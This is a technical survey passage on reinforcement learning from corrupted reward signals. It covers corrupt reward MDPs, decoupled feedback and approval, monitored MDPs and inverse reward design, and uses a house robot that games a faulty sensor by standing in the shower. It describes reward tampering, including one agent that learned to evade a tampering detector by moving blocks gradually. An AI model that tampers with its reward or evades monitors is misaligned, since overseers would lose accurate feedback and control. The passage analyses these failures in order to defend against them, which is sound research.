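Two negative brackets also give a positive product, so the worst policy combined with an inverted decoder, which reads annoyance as pleasure, is a second solution. Xie and colleagues rule it out by assuming that random actions do badly. With ten actions of which one is right, random choice earns 0.1, so the correct solution can score 0.9 and the inverted one only 0.1. With two actions, both can score 0.5, so the learner cannot tell praise from complaint.

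The method was tested on handwritten digits. The learner received an image of a digit and guessed its label. The feedback was another handwritten image, a 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong, and the learner was not told what these images meant. After 60,000 random guesses, it labelled 82% of new digits correctly, compared with 86% for a learner that received the reward itself.

Sorting the feedback images into clusters would also solve that task, but Xie and colleagues prove that clustering can fail in general. They construct ten versions, each with a different digit that means "right" while the other nine mean "wrong". When the learner guesses at random, each digit makes up a tenth of the feedback in every version, so the learner cannot tell from the feedback alone which digit means "right". It has to see which digit becomes more common when it acts on the context.

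The assumption fails if one of the robot's ten actions is to stand in the shower, which always produces the sound of running water. A decoder that outputs 1 for running water, paired with a policy that always showers, scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which equals the best score the correct solution can reach. Any noise in the ordinary feedback would make the shower solution score higher than the correct one.

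Later work loosens the assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the feedback depend on the action as well as the reward, but still not on the context. Feedback that sounds the same whenever the robot showers would then carry no information about reward, which is an improvement. A sensor that fails only in some contexts would still be a problem. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024) add conditional independence to the training objective by penalizing any information that the context and action carry about the feedback beyond what the decoded reward explains. This can help the learner find a decoder that satisfies conditional independence, if one exists. But if the real channel behaves differently in the shower, a decoder that recovers the true reward does not satisfy it.

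### Learning from examples of success

A designer can also show the agent what success looks like. A *success classifier* D learns to tell images of finished tasks from other images, by minimizing

−average of ln D(x) over the successes − average of ln(1 − D(x)) over the other images

When the training data contain equal numbers of success images and other images, the best classifier is D(x) = p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + p₋(x)), where p₊(x) and p₋(x) are the frequencies of image x among the successes and the others. The agent then uses D(x), or its logarithm, as its reward.

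The broken reward sensor no longer matters, because the robot doesn't use it. But the classifier can be wrong about images unlike any in its training data, and a robot that maximizes the classifier's output D will seek out images that it wrongly accepts as successes. The usual remedy is to add the images the robot reaches to the classifier's negative examples. If the classifier wrongly accepts images from an odd camera angle, those images soon become common among the negative examples but never appear among the success examples, so D falls toward 0 for them. Images of genuine success keep a reasonable score because they appear in both sets. If the robot's images come to match the success examples exactly, D is 1/2 everywhere.

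The method assumes that the examples are successes and that any outcome that looks like a success is one. If the robot sweeps the crumbs under a rug, the picture is the same as one of a clean floor, so retraining on pictures cannot separate the two.

### Reward as a preferred observation

*Active inference*, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, has no separate reward. The agent has a generative model, with which it infers hidden states from its observations, and a second distribution P*(o), which gives high probability to the observations it prefers. It trains the model by minimizing *variational free energy*, a quantity that falls as its beliefs explain the observations better. It chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*:

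G = −average of ln P*(o) − expected information gain

The average is over the observations the plan would produce, and the information gain is how much the agent would learn from them about hidden states. To use a reward signal, a designer includes r̂ among the observations and chooses P* so that high readings are likely. If ln P*(r̂) is r̂ plus a constant, optimizing the first term is the same as maximizing the expected signal.

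Suppose P* assigns probability 0.9 to a reading of 1 and 0.1 to a reading of 0. The shower always reads 1, so the first term is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. If scrubbing gives a reading of 1 in 80% of cases, the term is 0.54. For the robot to prefer scrubbing, it would have to learn over 0.44 more units of information from scrubbing than from the shower. It might do so at first, but this advantage disappears as the robot learns about its house. Unlike Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, this robot also pursues a preferred reading.

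An active inference agent can represent both the true reward and the state of the channel. It might infer that the sensor is broken and the house filthy, and still choose the shower, because its preference is over sensor readings. The designer could define the preference over hidden states instead, but would then have to know which part of the hidden state represents a clean house, which is the original problem.

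### Proxies for a hidden cause

Recorded rewards can mislead even when every reading is correct. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) give the example of medical records in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*. A doctor chooses treatments partly from unrecorded signs of severity, and severity also affects recovery. A learner with only the records may mistake the effect of severity for the effect of the treatment. This is *confounding*, in which a hidden factor influences both the action and its outcome.

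The same can happen if the robot learns from a housekeeper's records. Suppose half of all days are very dirty, and the housekeeper uses strong detergent on 90% of these but only 10% of the lighter days. Strong detergent works on all lighter days and 60% of very dirty ones, while mild detergent works on 90% of lighter days and 30% of very dirty ones. In the records, strong detergent succeeds on 64% of the days it was used and mild on 84%, so mild looks better. But if the robot used the same detergent every day, strong would succeed on 80% of days and mild on 60%.

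*Proxy variables*, recorded signs of the hidden factor, can correct this. Suppose muddy footprints appear on 80% of dirty days and 20% of light ones, and grit in the dust bin is a second sign. The learner finds a score for each footprint reading such that, among the days with strong detergent, the average score equals the average reward at every level of grit. The scores are 0.47 with footprints and 1.13 without. Footprints appear on half of all days, so the overall average is 0.80, which the learner correctly finds without observing how dirty the house was. Inverting a table of error rates, as in Wang and colleagues' correction for noisy rewards, would give the same scores.

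The calculation requires that the hidden dirt be the only link between the footprints and the grit, and between the footprints and the detergent. Grit must not affect the reward in any other way. The two signs must also be informative enough for the equations to have a solution. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos obtain their proxies from the recorded trajectories and correct the reward, but their model of what happens next is still an average over the situations in which the expert acted. The method recovers the effect of an action on the *recorded* reward, so if a wet sensor produced the record, the corrected average would still include its false 1s.

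### Tracking progress with unreliable sensors

Some rewards depend on what an agent did earlier. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must fetch coffee and then go to an office. The agent's position doesn't show whether it has the coffee. A *reward machine* tracks the agent's progress using a small set of stages, such as "no coffee yet", "has coffee" and "done", and moves between them when certain events occur.

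Earlier methods for learning such machines mostly assume perfect event detectors. Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, uses Bayes' rule instead. Coffee machines occupy 2 of the 108 squares in the office, so even a detector that is right 99% of the time leaves only a 0.65 probability of coffee when it goes off. The agent spreads its belief over the stages accordingly, and its reward at each step is

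(rise in the probability of "done") − (rise in the probability of "failed")

plus a bonus for progress toward the goal. To learn the machine itself, Prob-IRM draws several definite versions of each uncertain history and searches for a simple machine that accounts for most of them. It searches again when the machine's final beliefs disagree too much with how episodes actually ended.

In most of the main tests, only the detector for the first event was noisy, with a confidence of 100%, 90% or 80%. Prob-IRM performed about as well as a hand-written reward machine on most tasks, both in the office grid and in a world of moving coloured balls. A method that ignored noise did much worse when there was noise, and a recurrent network without a reward machine failed all the office tasks. When every detector in the coffee task was noisy, the learned machine beat the hand-written one because it accumulated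 small false probabilities of being "done" more slowly. At 80% confidence, performance began to fall when the task required visiting four locations in order, and fell drastically with five.

These results depend on the assumption that noise affects only the events during an episode, and that the agent knows for certain when the episode ends and whether it succeeded. A person might check the outcome, for instance, but the house robot has no such check.

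Prob-IRM also makes the mistake from the shower example, because it treats repeated readings as independent evidence. If the agent stays on one square and the detector keeps giving the same reading, the agent's belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. Parac and colleagues saw little practical harm from this, but where the reward is a change in belief, an agent could in principle earn reward by looking again.

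### Comparisons between behaviours the agent only partly sees

Another approach replaces the reward signal with human choices. A person compares two stretches of behaviour, A and B, and the learner fits a reward function under the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

and R is the total reward of each stretch. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study what happens when the learner cannot see the full state. Two histories may end with the same image but imply different beliefs, such as a bare floor after sweeping and a bare floor after the robot pushed the crumbs under the rug. A reward function of the image alone must score them equally. One based on the belief state can tell them apart, but the learner has to compute that belief with a world model that it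 has also learned, and errors in the model carry over into the reward.

Their analysis splits the resulting error into a part that shrinks as people make more comparisons, a part due to the faulty world model, and a bias from a stabilizing term in the fit. More comparisons do not remove the second part. They also prove that the expected error in the belief stays bounded over time if

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

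Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two states, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between their observation probabilities. In effect, the influence of past states must fade fast enough for old errors to disappear.

This condition is hard to meet when channels can be faulty. Suppose a working sensor breaks with probability 0.05 at each step and then stays broken. The overlap between "working" and "broken" is only 0.05, so κ_Φ would have to exceed 0.98, which means that observations would carry almost no information about the state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the belief might still be accurate. But the guarantee does not cover lasting faults, the same faults that made repeated readings useless as evidence.

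### What prediction leaves out

A latent state made of numbers is hard to inspect. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, have a language model write its latent state as a list of facts. The model must then predict the next state and observation from that list and the chosen action, without rereading the history. Otherwise, it might predict perfectly even with an empty list, so good predictions would not be evidence of a good latent state.

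The system learned from two text-based simulations, TextWorld and ScienceWorld, through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate predictions of the next observation. It predicted single steps about as well as a version that could reread the history, or better, and its lists matched the true state up to 57% better. After nine steps of prediction in TextWorld, the advantage reached 98% for a medium-sized model. However, that model scored only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for the version that could reread the history, so its lists were still mostly wrong or incomplete. The study does not test whether an agent acts better with the lists.

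Gao and colleagues define a latent state as *sufficient* if it keeps everything in the history that helps predict the next observation. The standard definition is stricter and requires everything that helps predict any future observation. Both definitions have the same gap, because they let a latent state treat two histories as identical if they lead to the same future observations whatever the agent does. Any reward computed from that latent state must then be the same for both histories.

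A good predictor has to remember the crumbs under the rug if the robot may one day lift it. If nobody ever will, and no smell or insect gives the crumbs away, remembering them improves no prediction. A model might keep the fact by accident, but its training does nothing to preserve it. Gao and colleagues' system even has a bonus for lists in which every fact matters to prediction, which would encourage it to drop the crumbs. A latent state can therefore be relied on to include task progress only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

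The observation must also occur in training. Parac and colleagues describe a version of the coffee task in which the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. Their method would learn a reward machine with no coffee stage, because no training history contains an office visit without coffee. The learned machine fits the data perfectly, but it would also reward an agent that came in through a new door without coffee.

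Reward readings are observations too, so a predictive model will keep track of whatever affects them. The robot's model will track water on the sensor, which changes the reading, but not crumbs under the rug, which have no effect on it. If a person occasionally lifts the rug and tells the robot what is there, the model will have to track the crumbs as well, because they affect the person's reports, which it also has to predict.

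## What reward data alone cannot settle, and what outside evidence adds

The person who lifts the rug gives the robot information that its reward sensor cannot provide. Without such help, the robot must infer the true reward from what it sees and the signals it receives. Everitt and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general, and that an agent can fail badly even under generous assumptions. They also worked out what extra information would be enough.

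### Corrupt reward decision processes

A *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, or CRMDP, is an MDP with one addition. Each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function C_s, which turns that reward into the signal:

r̂(s) = C_s(r(s))

The agent sees which state it is in and what the signal is, but it knows neither r nor C.

*Regret* measures how much true reward the agent loses because of its ignorance. Over t steps, it is

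(best expected total of true reward) − (agent's expected total of true reward)

where the best total belongs to a policy that knows the environment from the start. Since the agent does not know which environment it faces, Everitt and colleagues consider a whole class of environments and judge each policy by its worst-case regret, which is its largest regret in any of them. A policy here can depend on the entire history, so it covers every possible way of learning from past signals.

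### A mirror image for every environment

Suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then, by the *no-free-lunch theorem* for CRMDPs, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a state that was worth r is worth 1 − r. The mirror image's corruption function flips the reward back and then applies the original function C_s, so it turns x into C_s(1 − x). The two flips cancel, so every state produces the same reward signal as before, and actions have the same effects. The agent therefore sees the same histories with the same probabilities in both environments and behaves the same way.

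Let G be the total true reward that the agent expects to collect in the original environment over t steps. In the mirror image it collects t − G, since every step pays 1 minus what it paid before. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original. The worst policy there is the best one in the mirror image, where it collects t − m. The agent's regrets are

original: M − G

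mirror image: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These always add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original environment. Choosing the environment where M − m is largest completes the proof.

For the house robot, suppose scrubbing the kitchen is truly worth 0.8 per step and standing in the shower is worth 0, while the signals are 0.8 and 1. In the mirror image, scrubbing is worth 0.2, showering is worth 1, and the kitchen channel is the faulty one. Ignoring travel time, the regrets over 100 steps are:

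| Steps spent scrubbing | Regret in the original | Regret in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | 80 | 0 |

A robot can still start with a prior that makes the mirror image very improbable, perhaps because its designer knew that water damages electronics. It will then do well if the designer was right, but it cannot confirm this from experience. Every observation is as likely in one environment as in the other, so the odds between them never change, however many steps the robot takes.

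### Few faults in an easy environment

The theorem allows for bizarre environments in which every channel is faulty, so the agent might do better under assumptions that rule these out. Everitt and colleagues let the designer declare some states, perhaps a laboratory, *safe*, meaning that the channel certainly works there. The other states are *risky*, and at most q of them are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues chose not to limit the size of the errors, because the errors in the boat race and the shower are large.

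They also make the environment easy. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state, so it cannot fall into a trap. Good states are common. At least half of the risky states are worth 0.5 or more and at least 90% are worth 0.1 or more, so the agent doesn't have to find a single good state among thousands of worthless ones.

Even so, an agent built on the evidential reading can do almost as badly as possible. For any number n of risky states, at least two of which may be corrupt, there is a class of easy environments in which its long-run regret per step is

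1 − 1/n

An ordinary agent that maximises the signal has the same worst-case regret. With ten risky states, either agent could earn 0.1 per step while an informed agent would earn 1.

To prove this, let the possible rewards be 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and let the agent move to any risky state in one step. After visiting every state, the evidential agent settles on the one with the highest expected true reward. Now consider a second environment with the same signals, in which this favourite is really worth only 1/n and the state with the lowest signal is really worth 1. Only those two states are corrupt, so the second environment is within the limits. The agent sees the same signals there, settles on the same favourite and stays for good. (If its favourite already has the lowest signal, the proof needs no corruption at all.)

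A robot cannot solve the problem just by distrusting high signals. It might avoid a state with a perfect signal of 1 and choose one with a signal of 0.9, but in some environment in the class, the 0.9 signal is the faulty one. Quantilisation, which chooses at random among several states with high signals, gives some protection because no single fault can then ruin the result.

The proof requires the evidential agent's prior to give every environment in the class nonzero probability. It also requires that, in at least one environment, the agent expects strictly more true reward from one state than from any other once it has seen all the signals. A very uniform prior can fail the second condition by leaving the agent indifferent between states, but Everitt and colleagues note that such priors form a set of measure zero in any non-trivial class.

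This is a worst-case result, and an agent with a good prior may consider the damaging environment very unlikely. If two faults were scattered at random over a hundred states, the state the agent prefers would probably have an accurate signal. But an agent that seeks high signals will tend to find the states where a fault inflates the signal, as the boat did. An evidential agent can resist this only to the extent that its prior describes the faults correctly.

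### Why the designer must supply the observation model

A learning agent cannot acquire that description from experience, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. To infer the true reward, the agent needs an observation model, which they call a likelihood function. The agent can test its model of where the walls are by comparing predictions with observations, but it cannot test the likelihood function this way because the true reward never appears in its data. The designer therefore has to specify the function.

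The shower readings from earlier are an example. If the sensor reads 1 in 91% of cases, the data fit a 0.1 probability of a clean house and a 0.9 probability of a broken channel just as well as respective probabilities of 0.5 and 0.82.

The robot might learn from lamps and radios that water ruins electronics, and expect its reward sensor to fail in the same way. That inference is sensible, and is probably how a useful observation model would develop in practice. But the robot has never seen its reward sensor make an error, so the inference depends on an assumption in its model that water affects the sensor as it affects other electronics.

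A bad assumption can also be hard to correct, because if the likelihood function wrongly classes a real correction as uninformative, the agent will ignore it. One common likelihood function gives better actions a higher probability, on the assumption that the user is roughly rational. Feedback that someone has tampered with may not fit this pattern, so the agent may misread it. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors discuss an alternative that needs no likelihood function, in which the agent pursues the reward function its user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent can learn to predict that reward function from how users actually behave, but it would also adopt any mistake the user would have made.

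### Rewards that leave no trace

An agent that never receives a reward signal may still be able to find out its reward by experiment. Vanessa Kosoy considers such agents in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. In her example of a hopeless case, two hypotheses recommend different actions but predict the same observations after every action, so no experiment can tell them apart. She compares this to a donor who cares about an undetectable monster instead of people in Africa. The donor may never see those people either, but someone could check on them.

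Kosoy points out that trying to avoid the problem by replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given everything the agent has observed, leaves the agent's expected return unchanged but distorts its regret. If the robot gives the original house and its mirror image equal probability, scrubbing and showering both have an expected reward of 0.5, so neither looks like a mistake. But the robot loses an average of 40 units of reward per hundred steps compared with one that knows which house it is in.

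Kosoy's solution is to base rewards on what she calls *instrumental states*. Two situations are the same instrumental state if any given course of action would lead to the same probabilities of future observations in both. The reward must vary continuously with these probabilities, and an even mixture of two states must be worth the average of the two. She proves that for any such reward, there is an experiment and a way of scoring its outcome such that the average score equals the reward when the experiment began.

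Experiments can interfere with an agent's task. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so sends the machinery out of control and ruins the paperclips. The agent should therefore open the shutter only occasionally, while it learns which levers work. In another example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It sees every ball clearly, but has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier. Kosoy derives a regret bound for agents that, like this robot, observe the state fully, provided that the experiments have a bounded expected length and the agent cannot fall into a trap.

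Defining rewards over instrumental states rules out the no-free-lunch problem. An environment and its mirror image produce the same observations under every course of action, so an instrumental reward must assign them the same value. But the designer then has to specify which observable consequences make a house clean, and the reward signal cannot provide that information.

### Judging a state from somewhere else

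In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the reward the robot observes in the shower is too high, the rewards it observes in the kitchen can't reveal the error. With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in state s receives a report r̂_s(s′) about the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. Some reports may be blank. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless, or the robot could learn this from a story.

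Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt, and every report it receives lists A's reward as 0 and B's as 1. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

| True rewards of A and B | If each state reports only on itself | If each state reports on both |
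|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | neither | neither |
| 0 and 0 | B | A and B |
| 1 and 1 | A | A and B |
| 1 and 0 | A and B | A and B |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only the last row, because that row would need two corrupt states. With decoupled feedback, it can rule out every row but the first, so both rewards are determined.

It is lucky here that the reports agree. If A reported 0 and 1 while B reported 1 and 1, the agent would know that one state was corrupt but not which. A third state would settle the matter by a majority vote. In general, the agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if, for each state, it can receive reports either

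- from at least one safe state, or
- from more than 2q states, where at most q are corrupt.

In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so the correct ones form a majority and all agree. Everitt and colleagues also prove that the evidential agent's regret per step then falls to zero in the long run, whereas the same kind of agent could do almost as badly as possible with ordinary feedback.

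The proof shows that learning is possible, but not that it is quick. It uses an agent that wanders at random, and its bound on the expected time is

4 × D × (number of actions)^(2D) × (number of states)³

where D is the longest expected journey between two states by the best route. With ten states, four actions and D = 5, this is about 21 billion steps. A more purposeful agent should need far fewer.

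A majority of correct reports can also come from repeated visits to one state, if faults occur at random. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) both study learners that receive an arbitrary false reward with a fixed probability at each step and an uncorrupted, if noisy, reward otherwise. *Learning to Trust Experience* (2026) describes a test in which random numbers replace 30% of the rewards during the middle part of training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a single random draw determines whether all the test results for a group of answers are reversed, and training still pushes in the right direction on average if this happens less than half the time. The paper notes that this result depends on its corruption rule and is not a property of faulty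 verifiers in general. Repeated visits do not help with a stuck sensor, so in that case the correct reports have to come from elsewhere.

### Faults that follow the robot or the evaluator

The theorem assumes that a fault depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes. This is plausible for a sensor that fails under running water. Once the robot is in the kitchen, it can receive an accurate report about the shower.

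The assumption is much less plausible for mistakes of judgement. Suppose the homeowner thinks that any room smelling of bleach is clean. If the robot asks about a dirty, bleached bathroom from ten different rooms, it will get the same wrong answer in each. Formally, all ten rooms are then corrupt, so taking a vote among them does not correct the error. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption suits sensory errors better than irrational or mistaken evaluators.

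Lasting damage can also defeat a majority vote. Suppose the house has ten rooms and the shower permanently breaks the receiver that carries all the robot's reports. The state must now include the receiver's condition, so there are 20 states, and the ten with a broken receiver are corrupt. A majority vote would need reports from more than 20 states, which is more than exist. The robot would have to rely on a safe state, such as a workshop where someone replaces the receiver before giving the robot any feedback.

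Watching what people do gives only limited protection. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, an agent infers the reward from the actions of a person who knows it. Everitt and colleagues describe a case with two states, in which the person always appears to be trying to stay in the second state and succeeds half the time. The person may really be trying to stay, or may be trying to leave, also succeeding half the time, while the agent misperceives the person's actions in that state. The first state provides no evidence either way. An agent that considers misperception less likely will stay in the second state forever, the worst choice if the person wants to leave.

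Stories and human evaluations are more promising because they can describe distant states, and the agent can receive them in many places or in a laboratory. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, other people's behaviour, stories and their parents. This works best when the sources do not share errors. For example, a homeowner who wrote the robot's reward function may well repeat the mistake about bleach when answering the robot's questions.

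### Looking for abrupt jumps in reward

An assumption about the shape of the true reward can sometimes replace outside feedback. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that nearby states have similar true rewards and that corrupt states stand out from their surroundings. The designer supplies a distance d between states such that

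|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of states x and y. The algorithm measures how badly each state's signal breaks this rule, and ranks the states accordingly. Starting with the worst, it marks states as corrupt until it reaches one that is consistent with all the unmarked states. If every corrupt state breaks the rule more badly than any sound one, the algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states.

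The algorithm then replaces each false signal with the lowest reward that the remaining states allow. In one of the test grids, a corner square has a signal of 11 and a square one step away has a signal of 7. The true rewards of the two squares can differ by at most 1, so the corner's signal must be false. The algorithm replaces it with 6, which happens to be the corner's true reward.

Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on two grids of 25 squares. An ordinary agent pursued the false rewards and collected a true reward of 48 per episode. With the detection algorithm, the agent collected 64 on both grids, the same as an agent trained on true rewards, but it needed about twice as many episodes to learn. The method is guaranteed to work only if an optimal route avoids all corrupt squares, but it also worked on the second grid, which had no such route.

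These are small grids built to suit the method. Many true rewards change abruptly, such as the reward for crossing a finishing line, and the algorithm could mark them as corrupt. It would also miss a fault that grows gradually as the robot approaches the steam from the shower. Smoothness alone does not rule out the mirror image used in the no-free-lunch proof, since flipping every reward leaves the differences between states the same size. The method rules it out only by assuming that corruption always causes a jump in reward.

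### Asking about an action other than the one taken

Decoupling can also apply to actions. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses two actions at each step, independently and from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer. The supervisor's approval takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise approval for its next action.

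Suppose an agent is equally likely to pick an apple, which has an approval of 1, or push a block, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next feedback. If the agent asks for feedback on the action it takes, picking apples scores 1 and pushing scores 10, so it learns to push. If it instead chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, it will have pushed the block half the time, whichever action it asks about. This raises both scores by an average of 5, to 6 for apples and 5 for pushing, so it learns to pick apples.

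In general, the method works if tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. Uesato and colleagues prove that this amount then cancels out of the average update for *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the probability of each action according to its feedback. The agent does not need to detect the tampering or estimate its size.

They tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks represents the current feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by moving the blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

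| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

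Most of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. An agent that maximises only immediate approval has no reason to seek out the blocks, though it will move them if they are in its way. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 26% to 12% with one algorithm and from 18% to 6% with the other. The agent that reached 6% had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its remaining tampering was presumably accidental.

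The detector network had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent. But the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test whether people could give equally good feedback. Each result is also an average of only two training runs. Some tampering might also raise the scores for tampering more than the scores for other actions. If pushing the block added 10 only to feedback about pushing, an agent that pushed with probability ε would see an average score of 10ε for pushing and 1 for apples. It would learn to pick apples only if ε was below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work in such cases if these actions are rare enough, but they did not prove it.

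### When seeing the reward has a cost

Outside feedback usually takes resources to obtain and is rarely available all the time. A *monitored Markov decision process* adds a monitor, which determines when the agent can see its reward. The monitor has its own state, which the agent's actions can affect, and using the monitor may incur a penalty. At each step, the agent observes either the true reward or a symbol meaning "not observed". It still has to maximise the true reward minus any penalties, including the reward it cannot see, so spilling water is equally bad whether or not the owner is there to watch.

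Many exploration methods fail here because they depend on optimism. They give untried options a high estimated value, try them and lower the estimate if the reward is lower. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, describe a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it takes the near one without pushing the button. It sees no reward, so it keeps its estimate and does the same thing again. Their method instead sends the agent to the state-action pair it has tried least, and does so less often as it gains experience. They prove that the method eventually learns the best policy if every reward is observable under some condition.

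Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, drop that last requirement. If the agent can never see some reward, many environments fit its experience equally well, and their algorithm assumes the worst of them. In some episodes it tries to observe rewards it has never seen, and in the others it assumes any still unseen are as low as possible. The guaranteed learning time grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. They show in a simpler setting that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

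The algorithm did better than Parisi and colleagues' method on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the rest. In a separate grid task where the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, it still learned to avoid squares whose rewards were never visible. Pessimism was correct in this task because those squares had the lowest reward, but the agent would have missed a high reward in any of them. The algorithm also needed 30% fewer steps when it knew in advance how the monitor worked.

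All these guarantees assume that the monitor is *truthful*, which means it can hide a reward but never falsify one. Kazemipour and colleagues assume this to exclude cases such as a monitor that always returns 0, and it also excludes the shower example. Without this assumption, pessimism would help little, because if any signal could be false, any state could have the lowest reward, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one state over another.

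In larger environments, an agent cannot keep a separate record for every state and has to estimate unseen rewards from similar states. Mohammedalamen warns in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* that the agent may overgeneralize, and proposes an algorithm that acts cautiously where rewards are unobservable and its estimates are uncertain. For example, a robot that has seen its reward only on tiled floors might assume that scrubbing with bleach is just as good for a carpet. A cautious robot would not scrub the carpet until someone showed it that doing so was safe.

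## Misspecified reward functions, and how to act while in doubt

A reward signal is often the output of a function that a designer wrote with particular situations in mind. If the designer tested the function only on tiled floors, a high score for scrubbing carpet with bleach is weak evidence that the designer would approve. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the whole written function as one observation of what the designer wanted, and works out what a robot can infer from it.

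### What a written reward function reveals

Their method describes behaviour by its features, such as the number of squares of each floor type that the robot crosses. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. The reward's author has true weights w* in mind but writes down a function, the *proxy*, with weights w̃ that may differ from w*.

The method assumes that authors tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour where they test them. The probability of writing w̃ is proportional to

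exp(β × w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that pursues w̃ in the training environment, so w* · φ̃ is the true reward that such a robot would earn there. The number β measures the author's skill. With β = 0 the author writes at random, and with a large β the author almost always writes one of the best proxies. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true weights are w is then

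P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the exponential over every proxy the author could have written. Dividing by Z(w) keeps the robot from favouring weights that simply give every behaviour a high reward. It is hard to compute, because each term requires working out how a robot would behave under a different proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a random sample of proxies instead, or a shortcut in which the robot pretends to have watched β demonstrations of the training behaviour and infers the weights from those.

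The proxy's weights affect the formula only through the behaviour they produce in training. If a feature never occurs in training, its weight in the proxy doesn't change that behaviour, so the robot remains as unsure of the feature's true weight as it was at the start.

### A floor the author never saw

Suppose the house robot is dripping wet and has to get back to its charger, and in the author's test home it can cross either six squares of tile or four of carpet. The author's reward is −1 for each tile square and −3 for each carpet square, so the robot crosses the tile. If a proxy reward also gave −1 for each carpet square, the robot would cross the carpet.

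The robot knows that each tile square has a true reward of −1, and gives equal probability to −1 and −3 for each carpet square. Let β be 0.5. If the carpet reward is −3, the tile route is worth −6 and the carpet route −12, and there is a 0.95 probability that the author writes a proxy favouring tile. If the carpet reward is −1, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and this probability is 0.27. After seeing a proxy that favours tile, the robot raises its probability that the carpet reward is −3 from 0.5 to 0.78.

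The robot then moves to a home with some freshly varnished floor. The proxy doesn't mention varnish, so varnish scores 0. The robot assigns a 90% chance to varnish being like tile and a 10% chance to wet wheels ruining it, with a true penalty of 20 per square. The proxy doesn't change these probabilities, since the test home had no varnish. To reach the charger, the robot can cross two squares of tile and two of varnish, or take a detour over eight squares of tile.

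| Route | Score under the proxy | True reward if varnish is like tile | True reward if varnish is fragile | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the varnish | −2 | −4 | −42 | −7.8 |
| Round by the tile | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

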